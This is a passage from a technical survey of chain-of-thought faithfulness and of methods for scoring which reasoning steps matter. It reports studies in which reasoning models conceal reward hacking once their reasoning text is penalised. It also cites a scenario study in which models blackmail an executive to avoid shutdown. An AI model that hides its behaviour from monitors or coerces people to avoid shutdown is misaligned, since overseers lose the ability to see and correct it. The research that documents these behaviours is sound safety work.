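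In the examples that von Recum and colleagues give, the models clearly processed the inserted text, rejected it and worked around it, although by the standard of 2023 the unchanged answers would suggest that the models had ignored their reasoning. So when a planted mistake doesn't change the answer, the model may never have used the step, or it may have used the step and corrected it. Researchers have to read or classify what the model writes next to tell which. Even that can fail, because models sometimes correct an error without mentioning it, as Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) found, according to *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026).

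Paraphrasing, which was supposed to preserve the meaning, was the most harmful change overall. Expressions of doubt such as "wait" or "let me check" appeared in 15.3% of sentences in undisturbed reasoning but only 6.8% in the paraphrased text. The models continued in the same confident style, with doubt in 7.6% of the sentences that followed. For four of the five models von Recum and colleagues compared on this point, an early paraphrase shortened the reasoning by about 60%.

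Expressing doubt also seems to help directly. On logic problems, adding "Wait" after an unrelated chain of reasoning near the beginning raised the share of problems passed by 20.5 percentage points on average. Adding it after a planted wrong step at the same point raised the share by only 0.9 points. This finding about writing style is useful for training, but it doesn't identify the cause of any particular mistake.

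This evidence has another limitation for developers trying to understand failures. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that the models had solved. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which corrupts single steps to find where in a chain they influence the answer most, also keeps only cases with correct final answers. This is sensible because it separates the effect of the change from the difficulty of the problem, but it means that both studies describe how successful reasoning withstands damage. Unsuccessful reasoning might depend more or less on its written steps.

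### How people misread reasoning text

Readers of a chain of thought tend to assume that each step depends on the ones it appears to follow from. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg tested whether people can identify which steps influence later ones. They changed steps in a chain to measure which earlier steps influenced a later one, then asked people to pick the influential step from four options. People were right 29.3% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

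The text may not contain the information the readers needed, so they were not necessarily careless. A model can settle on its answer long before it stops writing, which Boppana and colleagues (2026) call "performative" reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites this work, along with a proposal by Levy and colleagues to treat the chain as an "externalized computational state". On that view, the model uses the text to carry results forward, like notes in the margin of a calculation, and a reader who takes it for a full account will fill the gaps with plausible connections.

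Misreading a model's written reasoning can lead to bad changes as well as bad diagnoses. An editor preparing training examples might remove hesitations and repeated checks to make the reasoning clearer. The paraphrasing results suggest that a model trained on the edited text could become worse at catching its own mistakes, though von Recum and colleagues changed chains while the model was running and did not train on them.

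### Why the text and the computation differ

One proposed cause is that a transformer computes many things in parallel, with different attention heads and features contributing to the same output, while a chain of thought is a single sequence of words. Barez and colleagues argue that the chain can therefore describe at best part of the computation. In work that Pan and colleagues review, Brinkmann and colleagues analysed a small transformer trained to find paths through a tree. The model worked backwards from the goal one level per layer, and used some token positions as working memory for several partial paths at the same time. A sentence-by-sentence account would have to describe these paths one after another, although the model processed them together.

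*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports a mismatch between how Claude 3.5 Haiku added two numbers and how it explained the calculation. When the model added 36 and 59, one group of features estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. It had presumably learned the explanation from human texts and the calculation from being trained to predict answers.

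The parallel structure explains why a chain is incomplete, but not why it so often omits a hint that would take five words to mention. Training offers a simpler explanation for these omissions. A reward for correct final answers, the main kind that *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes, gives a model no reason to list what influenced its answer. Training may even discourage this if raters prefer a proper argument to an admission that the model copied a professor's answer.

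### When the model needs the text

Some tasks are too long for a single run of the network, so the model depends on what it writes to complete them. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Emmons and colleagues (2025) and Von Arx (2025) both found that chains of thought tend to be faithful when the model needs them to perform the task. The argument for treating written reasoning as an explanation is strongest for calculations. If a model can multiply two long numbers only by writing out the partial products, those products are part of the process that produced the answer, and a mistake in one of them is likely the cause of a wrong answer.

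Chen and colleagues list as a limitation that their tasks were easy enough for the models to answer without written reasoning. But they also found that faithfulness was lower on harder questions, which seems to contradict the argument from necessity. The two points are compatible if what matters is how hard the hint is to use. A hint that the answer is C takes no work to follow, even in a question about quantum chemistry. A harder question makes the hint more attractive without making it harder to use. The argument from necessity would apply if the model had to work out the hint in writing.

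As a rough rule, developers can trust written reasoning more about the steps of a long derivation than about biases, guesses and simple shortcuts. A model can follow these without writing anything down, and many reasoning failures involve them.

Models also need written reasoning for fewer tasks than they used to. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (Draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models that predict text better in pretraining can also do more without a chain of thought. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (OpenAI, 2026) concludes that written reasoning will reveal less about models as they become more intelligent, partly because they will need it less and partly because they will have more control over what they write.

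### What happens when training penalises the text

Penalising chains of thought that reveal harmful behaviour may not stop the behaviour. Baker and colleagues (2025) found that models trained this way can learn to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing to behave harmfully, as *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* recounts.

Google later produced the same effect by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (taking shortcuts that earn reward without doing the task properly) also applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

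Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's safety report. The run was small and did not feed into any production model. The 61% refers to how often hacking-related words appeared. Over the same period, signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common, so anyone who judged the run by its reasoning text would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour was getting worse. In a comparable run where the thoughts were no longer visible, the frequency of hacking-related words stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty on the text caused the change. Google uses the accident to illustrate why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

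OpenAI also graded chains of thought by mistake, investigated, and concluded that this was unlikely to have had substantial effects. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research found the evidence fairly persuasive and estimated that it removed 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. The size of the effect probably depends on how strong the penalty is and how easily a model can continue the behaviour without mentioning it in its chain of thought. Still, a developer who trains on chains of thought risks losing the evidence needed to tell whether the training worked.

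### Making the answer follow from the text

A more promising approach is to change the system so that the written steps actually produce the answer. Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) built such a system in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. A language model translates the question into a mixture of plain-language subquestions and formal code, and an ordinary program then runs the code to get the answer. The code is written in a language suited to the task, such as Python for arithmetic or a standard planning language for planning.

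Take a library that has 40 books, lends out 15 and receives two boxes of six. The model might write:

```
books = 40
lent = 15
received = 2 * 6
answer = books - lent + received
```

Python then returns 37. If the model had written `received = 2`, Python would have returned 27, and the developer could find the line responsible, correct it and confirm that the answer changes. A hidden hint can affect the result only by changing the code.

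With Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, the method beat ordinary chain-of-thought prompting on nine of ten benchmarks in 2023. The relative gain in accuracy was 6.3% on mathematical word problems, 3.4% on planning, 5.5% on questions that combine several facts and 21.4% on working out family relationships. This kind of faithfulness therefore need not reduce accuracy, but the gains aren't evidence that the model itself reasons better, because some of the improvement comes from handing the calculation to a program that doesn't make arithmetic mistakes. In planning, a conventional planner does the search, so a developer who used the method on the three-block puzzle would learn whether the model had described the blocks correctly, but nothing about its ability to plan.

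The guarantee also covers only what happens after the code is written. If the model leaves out the fact that C is on A, the code fully explains the illegal plan but not the omission. Many questions also have no suitable formal language. For example, nobody can run a program to decide whether an essay's argument is fair, or which of two diagnoses better fits an unusual patient. *Lie to Me* raises this objection to symbolic translation in general and describes it as infeasible for open-ended reasoning.

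Training methods that tie the answer to the chain can cover more of these cases because they leave the reasoning in ordinary language. *Measuring AI Reasoning* gives two earlier examples. Wang and colleagues (2022) penalised models whose answers stayed the same when researchers altered the reasoning. Swaroop and colleagues (2025) used interventions on important steps as a training signal, which improved results on standard mathematics benchmarks.

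In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) distinguish two routes by which information can travel from the prompt to the answer, one through the chain and one direct. They add restrictions to reinforcement learning that weaken the direct route. One masks attention from the answer to the prompt, so the model has to rely on the chain when it answers. Another masks only the backward pass, so the model computes its answer as usual but the training update does not strengthen the direct route. They tested these restrictions on arithmetic with hints, on code repair in which the model could cheat, and on mathematics problems where wrong hints appeared only after training. In all three, both the models' behaviour and the measured flow of information shifted towards the chain.

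Measuring that flow is difficult. A common method is to record how much the probabilities of possible answers change after an intervention. Jia and colleagues found that this method can fail when one answer already has nearly all the probability, and that gradient-based measures are more stable.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a reward for chains that are informative about the model's own output. In the standard definition, the mutual information between a chain $C$ and an output $Y$ is the uncertainty about the output minus the uncertainty that remains once the chain is known:

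$$I(C; Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C)$$

This reward needs no labels and no judge to detect bad behaviour, so unlike the training in Google's run, it gives the model no incentive to hide that behaviour. Bakker and Anwar tested it on three models whose chains had become less informative, one of them through training against a monitor, and it improved monitoring for all three. In models whose chains had not degraded, the reward also made the written reasoning more relevant to the final answer.

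An informative chain can still give the wrong reason. If a model always writes a confident argument for the hinted option and then chooses that option, the chain predicts the answer perfectly without mentioning the hint. Masking attention to the prompt has a similar weakness, because the model can read the hint while it writes the chain and pass on only the conclusion. These methods give the written steps more influence over the answer, but they cannot ensure that the steps include everything that influenced them. To check this, researchers have to measure the effect of individual steps or examine the activations behind them.

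## Measuring which reasoning steps matter

A model generates each step in a chain of thought and then uses it as input for later steps, so researchers had to adapt input attribution to measure how much a step matters. The simplest adaptation groups word-level scores by sentence. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* scores every generated token against all earlier tokens, then averages the scores between each pair of sentences. Averaging can give a low score to a sentence with one decisive number among twenty unimportant words. Liang and colleagues avoid this problem by using signed word scores, which they can add up to get a sentence's contribution.

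Other methods change or hide a whole sentence at once. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) chose sentences as their unit of analysis because sentences are more coherent than tokens and less likely than paragraphs to combine several steps. They studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open reasoning model with about 14 billion parameters. They selected ten competition mathematics problems from the MATH benchmark that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and collected one correct and one incorrect chain for each. The 20 chains averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. GPT-4o sorted the sentences into eight types, including stating a plan, recalling a fact, calculating, and expressing doubt or backtracking.

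### Resampling the rest of the chain

The early-answering test of Lanham and colleagues can also score a single sentence, if researchers cut the chain just before and just after it and compare the answers. When Bogdan and colleagues did this, calculations had the largest effect. But this test underrates plans, because a plan affects the answer only after the model has carried it out. They therefore let the model finish its reasoning. To score a sentence $S_i$, they:

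1. kept everything before $S_i$ and had the model write 100 new continuations, each beginning with some replacement sentence $T_i$
2. kept $S_i$ as well and had the model write another 100
3. discarded the continuations from step 1 in which $T_i$ meant much the same as $S_i$
4. compared the final answers of the two groups.

For step 3, a separate small model turned each sentence into a vector, and two sentences counted as similar if the cosine similarity of their vectors was at least 0.8, the median in the data. With $A'$ for the answers without the sentence and $A$ for the answers with it, the score is

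$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}[p\|q] = \sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$ measures how much two distributions differ, and is zero when they are identical. Suppose 80% of continuations without the sentence end in the answer 20 and the rest in 19, and including the sentence reverses these shares. The score is then $0.8 \ln 4 + 0.2 \ln \tfrac{1}{4} \approx 0.83$. It is the same whether 19 or 20 is correct, so a high score doesn't show whether the sentence helped.

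One of the ten problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20 bits. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 0110 in four bits and its initial zero does not count. In its thirteenth sentence, the model proposed converting the number to decimal. The share of continuations that reached 19 had been falling since the sixth sentence, but it rose sharply at this one. Forcing the model to answer immediately did not reveal this effect.

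Averaged over the 20 chains, plans and expressions of doubt had higher importance than recalled facts and calculations. Bogdan and colleagues found the same pattern in a second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on the same ten problems. A likely reason is that earlier decisions often determine the calculations. Once the model has decided to convert the number to decimal, for example, nearly every continuation contains the same multiplications. Few replacements for a calculation therefore differ in meaning from the original, which also makes its score less reliable. Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates become noisy with fewer than about ten such replacements.

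### Reading attention and blocking it

Measuring importance with attention weights takes much less computation. Bogdan and colleagues averaged each attention head's weights between pairs of sentences, then calculated how much attention each sentence received from sentences at least four positions later. Some heads, which they call receiver heads, focused on a handful of sentences, and largely the same heads did so on different problems. These heads attended most to plans, doubts and self-checks, and least to calculations.

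Attention to a sentence doesn't prove that the sentence had an effect, so the researchers also disabled some of the model's 1,920 attention heads. Disabling the 512 heads with the narrowest focus reduced accuracy on 32 problems from 64.1% to 27.7%, while disabling 512 less focused heads from the same layers reduced it to 37.3%. With 256 heads disabled, accuracy was 48.8% and 52.7% respectively, a difference well within the margin of error. The narrowly focused heads therefore seem to matter somewhat more than others, but this is weak evidence that the sentences they attend to are the important ones.

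Blocking attention to a sentence is a more direct test of its causal effect. The researchers prevented all later tokens from attending to one sentence, in every layer and head, and measured how much the model's predictions changed at each later position. This gave a score for every pair of sentences. In the base-16 problem, the scores linked the sentence where the model decided to check its first answer with two later ones. The first, thirty sentences later, stated the conflicting result, and in the other the model tried to explain the conflict by leading zeros. A developer could use such links to trace a wrong conclusion to its origin.

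These methods agree only weakly. The scores from blocking attention had an average rank correlation of 0.20 with those from resampling, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five positions apart. Receiver-head scores had a correlation of 0.22 with a sentence's later effects under resampling. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial, because the methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. The correlations suggest that all the methods detect something real, but they are so low that one method's ranking of the sentences in a particular chain is a poor guide to another's. Self-checks, for example, received a lot of attention from receiver heads but had little effect on the final answer.

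### Removing one unit at a time

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, developed a method called AttriCoT that produces a score for every pair of steps without generating any new text. It divides the prompt into units $x_1, \ldots, x_S$, and the chain and final answer into units $y_1, \ldots, y_T$. For each output unit it records the average log probability of the tokens that the model originally wrote:

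$$\ell_t = \frac{1}{|y_t|} \sum_{j} \log P(y_{t,j} \mid x, y_{<t}, y_{t,<j})$$

The method assumes that each earlier unit adds a fixed amount to this value when it is present:

$$\ell_t = \sum_{s=1}^{S} \alpha_{s,t}\, \mathbb{1}[x_s] + \sum_{\tau=1}^{t-1} \beta_{\tau,t}\, \mathbb{1}[y_\tau] + \gamma_t + u_t$$

Here $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the unit is in the text and 0 if it isn't, $\gamma_t$ is a constant, and $u_t$ is whatever the sum fails to capture. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the importance scores. To estimate them, AttriCoT deletes each unit in turn, runs the model once over the remaining text, and records $\ell_t$ for every unit that is left. It then chooses the coefficients that minimise

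$$\sum_{i} \big(\ell_t^{(i)} - \hat{\ell}_t^{(i)}\big)^2 + \lambda \Big(\sum_s |\alpha_{s,t}| + \sum_\tau |\beta_{\tau,t}|\Big)$$

where $i$ runs over the versions of the text that still contain $y_t$, and $\hat{\ell}$ is the value that the sum predicts. The penalty $\lambda$ pushes small coefficients towards zero. Wei and colleagues set it to zero in their experiments.

Take the library that has 40 books, lends out 15 and receives two boxes of six. Treat the question as one unit, and suppose the model writes:

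1. Two boxes of six are 12 books.
2. 40 − 15 = 25.
3. 25 + 12 = 37.

Invented log probabilities might look like this:

| Deleted unit | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| question | −2.4 | −2.0 | −0.5 |
| step 1 | – | −0.3 | −1.4 |
| step 2 | −0.4 | – | −1.1 |
| step 3 | −0.4 | −0.3 | – |

Writing $\alpha$ for the effect of the question on step 3, and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ for the effects of steps 1 and 2, the last column gives four equations:

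$$\begin{aligned}
\alpha + \beta_1 + \beta_2 + \gamma &= -0.2 \\
\beta_1 + \beta_2 + \gamma &= -0.5 \\
\alpha + \beta_2 + \gamma &= -1.4 \\
\alpha + \beta_1 + \gamma &= -1.1
\end{aligned}$$

There are four unknowns, so the fit is exact. Subtracting each lower equation from the top one gives $\alpha = 0.3$, $\beta_1 = 1.2$ and $\beta_2 = 0.9$. Each coefficient is the drop in log probability when that unit is deleted. This holds for chains of any length, as long as the method deletes one unit at a time and applies no penalty. The regression becomes useful only when some runs delete several units together.

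A drop of 1.2 means that the typical token of step 3 becomes about 30% ($e^{-1.2}$) as probable as before. AttriCoT measures only direct effects. The question scores only 0.3 for step 3, even though both earlier steps came from it, because the text of those steps stays in place when the question is removed.

For a prompt of 20 sentences and a chain of 200, AttriCoT needs 221 runs, one for each deleted sentence and one with nothing deleted. Resampling at the same level of detail needs 100 continuations at each of the chain's 200 sentences. It doesn't need a separate set of replacements, because the continuations that keep one sentence can also serve as replacements for the next.

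| Method | What it changes | What it measures | Computation for this chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | replaces a sentence and everything after it | final answers | 20,000 continuations |
| Receiver heads | nothing | attention from later sentences | 1 run |
| Blocking attention | hides a sentence from later tokens | predictions at every later token | 201 runs |
| AttriCoT | deletes a unit | probability of each later unit as written | 221 runs |

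The gap is larger than these counts suggest, because the model needs one run for each token it writes, and a single continuation can therefore take thousands of runs. The chains in *Thought Anchors* had about 29 tokens per sentence. If the average continuation is half as long as the chain, resampling requires the model to write about 58 million tokens. AttriCoT processes about 1.4 million tokens in total, and each run covers a whole text.

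### Checking the scores with perturbation curves

Fewer computations are an advantage only if the scores are accurate. Wei and colleagues tested this with perturbation curves. For each output unit, they deleted the $k$ earlier units that a method ranked highest and measured how far the unit's average log probability fell:

$$D_t(k) = \ell_t(\text{full text}) - \ell_t(\text{top } k \text{ units deleted})$$

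They increased $k$ until they had removed a fifth of the earlier units, then calculated the area under the curve. A good ranking puts the influential units first, so the curve rises quickly and the area is large.

The test covered four open reasoning models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The main comparison was with a version of the masking score from *Thought Anchors*, which measures how much the model's whole set of predictions shifts when a sentence is removed. The table gives AttriCoT's lead over the stronger of two variants, as a range across the four models.

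| Dataset | Content | AttriCoT's lead in area |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 3% to 19% |
| MATH500 | competition mathematics | 10% to 17% |
| MMLU-Pro | 14 academic subjects | 9% to 16% |
| GPQA-Diamond | graduate-level science | 12% to 21% |
| ZebraLogic | logic puzzles | −0.2% to 4% |

Asking a language model to rank the units worked much worse than AttriCoT. On GSM8K chains from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, AttriCoT's area was 231, while the best ranking by GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, had an area of 136. Deleting pairs of units as well as single ones doubled the computation and increased AttriCoT's area by at most about 1%.

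The test favours AttriCoT because the curve measures the same quantity that AttriCoT uses to score units. AttriCoT's ranking is therefore guaranteed to be the best possible when only one unit is deleted. Its lead mainly shows that the effects of single deletions predict the effect of deleting many units. The curves also average over every unit in the output, so they don't show that the top-ranked steps affected whether the final answer was correct.

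### Why the methods disagree

AttriCoT measures how much a step matters within one particular text, while resampling measures how much it changes what the model tends to do. In the library example, deleting "40 − 15 = 25" makes "25 + 12 = 37" less probable, so the subtraction gets a high AttriCoT score. Resampling would give the same step a score near zero, because a model that rewrites its reasoning from that point will almost certainly do the subtraction anyway and reach 37. Finding out where the 25 in this chain came from therefore requires AttriCoT, but someone who wants future chains to be correct more often probably needs resampling.

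Different versions of resampling can also disagree. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* scores a step by its advantage, a quantity from reinforcement learning. With $V(s)$ for the probability of reaching a given answer from the text so far, and $Q(s, a)$ for that probability once step $a$ has been added,

$$A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s)$$

Unlike a KL divergence, the advantage is negative for a step that makes the answer less likely. The researchers estimated it from 50 continuations at each step, using versions of Qwen3 with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They called a step consequential if they were at least 95% confident that it changed the probability by more than 0.1. Such steps were rare and hard to recognise. In one chain, the model began two self-checks with "Alternatively, maybe" and then suggested that something was wrong. One check had no effect. In the other, the model found a sign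 error, which raised the probability of its final answer from about 52% to 94%.

Their results also differ from the finding that planning and backtracking matter most. In correct answers from the 1.7-billion-parameter model with its reasoning mode on, calculations and expressions of doubt were the sentence types most likely to be consequential. This could be because the advantage measure does not discard replacements with the same meaning, or because a smaller model makes more arithmetic mistakes, so getting a calculation right matters more. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak correlation between a step's type and its importance. The ranking of types in *Thought Anchors* is therefore better treated as an average over 20 chains than as a rule for identifying important sentences.

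Many chains may have no consequential step. In 61% of its responses with reasoning mode on, the 1.7-billion-parameter model was more likely than not to reach the correct answer when continuing from any point in the response, compared with 24% with the mode off. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* takes this to mean that the model has effectively solved such problems before it starts to write. But the continuations also contain reasoning, so the result fits equally well with a model that needs to reason and has many reliable ways of doing so.

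#### Steps that hide each other's importance

If a chain works out the same number twice, deleting either copy changes little because the other remains. Both copies get low scores, although deleting the two together might ruin the answer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, address this by testing each step twice. They alter the numbers in the step and measure the change in the probability of the model's original answer $y^*$, first with the earlier steps intact and then with the numbers in those steps altered too. With $s$ for the step, $s'$ for its altered version and $c$ for the condition of the earlier steps, their score is

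$$\Delta_c = P(y^* \mid c, s) - P(y^* \mid c, s'), \qquad \text{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|\Delta_{\text{intact}}| + |\Delta_{\text{altered}}|\big)$$

A second copy of a calculation might have no effect while the first is intact but a large effect once the first is wrong. The second copy would then get a moderate score.

Most steps still scored close to zero. For a 7-billion-parameter model on the AIME competition problems, the average score was about 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. In Kimi-K2.6, a 2026 open model with over a trillion parameters, more than 30% of the steps on MATH scored 0.005 or less. Zhao and colleagues call these steps "decorative". That may be too strong, because their test makes the model answer immediately after the step, so a plan whose benefits come later would score low. The older test that Bogdan and colleagues criticised has the same problem.

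Nikankin and colleagues instead looked for a small set of steps that is enough to reach the correct answer. They removed steps one by one, starting with those with the least influence according to gradients, and kept each removal only if the model could still answer correctly and the remaining text was natural for it. Across five models and two sets of mathematics problems, between 18% and 31% of the steps were enough on average. Removing steps in random order left 22% to 33%, and for one model on one dataset, random order left fewer steps than the gradient order. Many different sets of steps are apparently enough, so these results are not strong evidence for a small core of important steps. Whether a step counts as important depends partly on which steps the procedure removed before it.

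Redundancy can also arise after a sentence is changed, because the model may return to the original idea a few sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) counted how many rounds of resampling it took before an idea stopped coming back, then scored each sentence using only the continuations in which its idea never returned. They applied this to a fictional scenario in which a company's AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Four open models sometimes responded with blackmail. Ordinary resampling gave similar importance to every type of sentence. When the researchers excluded continuations in which the idea returned, sentences planning the blackmail stood out as important, while statements about self-preservation had almost no effect. A developer who only read these chains might have tried to train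 away the statements about self-preservation, which would probably have done little to prevent the blackmail.

#### Unnatural text and limited continuations

Deleting a step can leave a gap that itself affects the model's response, just as deleting words from a prompt can. Macar and colleagues studied a related problem with inserted sentences. In the blackmail scenario, sentences written by hand or copied from other chains had effects close to zero, while sentences the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the blackmail. On MATH, however, 32% of the model's own sentences did not change the reasoning around them, compared with 9% of the handwritten ones. Artificial edits were therefore too weak in the blackmail scenario but not on MATH, so researchers need to check for this bias separately on each kind of task.

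Some researchers replace a step and let the model rewrite everything after it, so later text can adapt. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) defines the probability that a step is both necessary and sufficient for the correct answer. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) estimates this probability by corrupting a step, generating many new continuations and checking how often the answer becomes wrong. Replacing a step avoids the gap that deleting it would leave, but takes about as much computation as other forms of resampling.

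Resampling can also mislead, especially when researchers limit the length of the continuations. A model may succeed from a late point in its chain only because less work remains. To separate this from real progress, Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, cut chains at various points, allowed up to 1,024 more tokens of reasoning, and compared the results with fresh attempts given the same total number of tokens. The study covered 89 MATH problems and two small models. Only one of the 178 problem-model pairs met the criterion for a partial chain whose benefit fresh attempts could not match. Most apparent breakthroughs were the points where the rest of the solution began to fit within the token limit.

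### What people have done with the scores

The most developed use of these scores is shortening reasoning chains. On MATH, Zhao and colleagues found that Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy when they removed the lowest-scoring half of its steps, but lost accuracy quickly when they removed the highest-scoring steps. They then fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model on 300 chains shortened by removing low-scoring steps. On new MATH problems, its accuracy stayed at 88% while its average chain fell from 732 tokens to 488. The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but it is one third. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 76% to 87% and length fell by a fifth. Two other methods of training for shorter reasoning reduced accuracy on MATH, so the scores probably helped. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* also removed low-scoring steps, which raised the average step score from 0.41 to 0.88,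 but it tested this on only ten questions.

These gains are more in efficiency than in reasoning. The chains were fairly short and the problems fairly easy for the models. A check that finds no error does not change that answer, so pruning may remove it even though the habit of checking would prevent a mistake on a harder problem. Zhao and colleagues did not test the shortened model on harder problems.

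Importance scores could also help decide where a model should try again. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) starts from one chain, branches into several continuations at a point chosen by the model's confidence rather than by attribution, and takes a majority vote. Accuracy varied considerably with the position of the branch, and good positions beat the usual method of sampling whole chains independently, with less computation. Bulut's results offer some support for reusing part of a chain. In all nine cases that allowed an exact comparison, continuing a late partial chain succeeded more often than restarting with the same total number of tokens.

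For this to be practical, scoring steps has to take much less computation than generating 20,000 continuations. Language models that only read the chain aren't good enough yet. In tests by Nikankin and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro was at most 60% accurate at telling important steps from removable ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes on the activations of the model that wrote the chain were at least 80% accurate and needed only the text up to that step, so a system could estimate importance while the model is still writing. But the labels for these probes came from the same gradient-based removal procedure that barely beat a random order, so predicting them accurately doesn't guarantee finding the best places to intervene.

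Bogdan and colleagues suggest that step scores will make it easier to debug failed reasoning, and others propose using them to weight rewards in training. Researchers could test the debugging claim directly by taking chains that ended in wrong answers, restarting each one just before its highest-scoring harmful step, and comparing the results with restarts at random points, at points of low confidence and from the beginning. Each method would get the same number of tokens, including those used to calculate the scores. None of these studies makes this comparison or measures step importance on planning problems such as Blocksworld, where a program could identify the first illegal move and check whether the highest-scoring step came before it.

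## Using attribution to guide training

Developers can also use attribution scores in training to decide which parts of a model's own solutions to reinforce most, or which examples the model should learn from.

### Four answers and their rewards

Suppose the model writes four answers to the library problem, in which a library has 40 books, lends out 15 and receives two boxes of six, so the correct total is 37.

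| Answer | Reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|
| 40 − 15 = 25. Note that 15 is less than 40. 2 × 6 = 12. 25 + 12 = 37. | 1 | +1 |
| 40 − 15 = 25. Two boxes add 2 books. 25 + 2 = 27. | 0 | −1 |
| 40 − 15 = 35. 2 × 6 = 12. 35 + 12 = 47. | 0 | −1 |
| 2 × 6 = 12. 40 − 15 = 25. 25 + 12 = 37. | 1 | +1 |

In GRPO, an answer $i$ with reward $r_i$ has the advantage

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

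The rewards 1, 0, 0, 1 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so every token of a correct answer gets $(1 - 0.5)/0.5 = +1$ and every token of a wrong one gets −1. Training therefore encourages the pointless remark about 15 and 40 in the first answer as strongly as the steps that led to 37, and discourages the correct subtraction in the second answer as strongly as the mistake about the boxes.

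These errors partly cancel out over many answers. The correct subtraction appears in three of the four answers, two of them right, so its advantages add up to +1. The two mistakes appear only in wrong answers, so their advantages are negative. GRPO works, but it needs many samples to separate good steps from bad ones, and more of them as answers get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, calls the uniform advantage a crude approximation that still works for shorter answers. But reasoning models can produce long answers, and DeepSeek-R1's average about 23,000 tokens on problems from the AIME 2025 competition.

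Resampling could give each step its own advantage. VinePPO, one of the methods in Zhang's survey, does this during training, but it needs a great deal of extra generation. Researchers have therefore looked for signals that the model computes anyway. Most of their methods multiply the shared advantage by a weight for each token $t$:

$$\tilde{A}_{i,t} = w_{i,t}\,\hat{A}_i$$

The weights are never negative, so they can't change the sign of the advantage. The correct subtraction in the second answer might get a smaller penalty, but it can't get a reward.

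### Planning and anchor tokens

In *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) took their weights from the model's attention. They first studied Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. They sorted its attention heads by how far back each one attends on average, then compared the shortest-range heads with the longest-range ones.

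The short-range heads reveal where phrases begin. After "by the", the model can write "way" by looking at the last two words, but it has to look further back to start a new phrase. Let $a_{t,s}$ be the average attention that token $t$ pays to an earlier token $s$ in these heads. The quantity

$$D_t = \sum_{s \le t} a_{t,s}\,\min(t - s,\, 10)$$

is then large at the beginning of a phrase and small inside it. In the long-range heads, a few tokens keep receiving attention from much later text. Li and colleagues score each token by the average attention it gets from tokens 10 to 100 positions later. They call the tokens that open a phrase preplan tokens, and the ones that later text keeps returning to anchor tokens.

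They describe a rhythm in which a preplan token introduces an anchor. In 70 problems, 53% of the anchor peaks came at or just after a preplan peak, compared with 37% when they shuffled the positions, so the tendency is real but the rhythm is fairly loose. They also replaced individual tokens and let the model continue from there. The new text shared fewer words with the original when the replaced token was an anchor (an overlap of 0.53, against 0.63 for tokens with low scores). This shows that anchors influence what the model writes next, but the test doesn't measure whether they affect its chance of being right.

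During training, Li and colleagues multiplied the advantage of the top 40% of tokens by 1.5, in both correct and incorrect answers. Their best version, which they call coupled credit, also moves part of the bonus from an anchor that the preceding words almost determine to the token that introduced it, because training can do little with a token that has hardly any alternatives.

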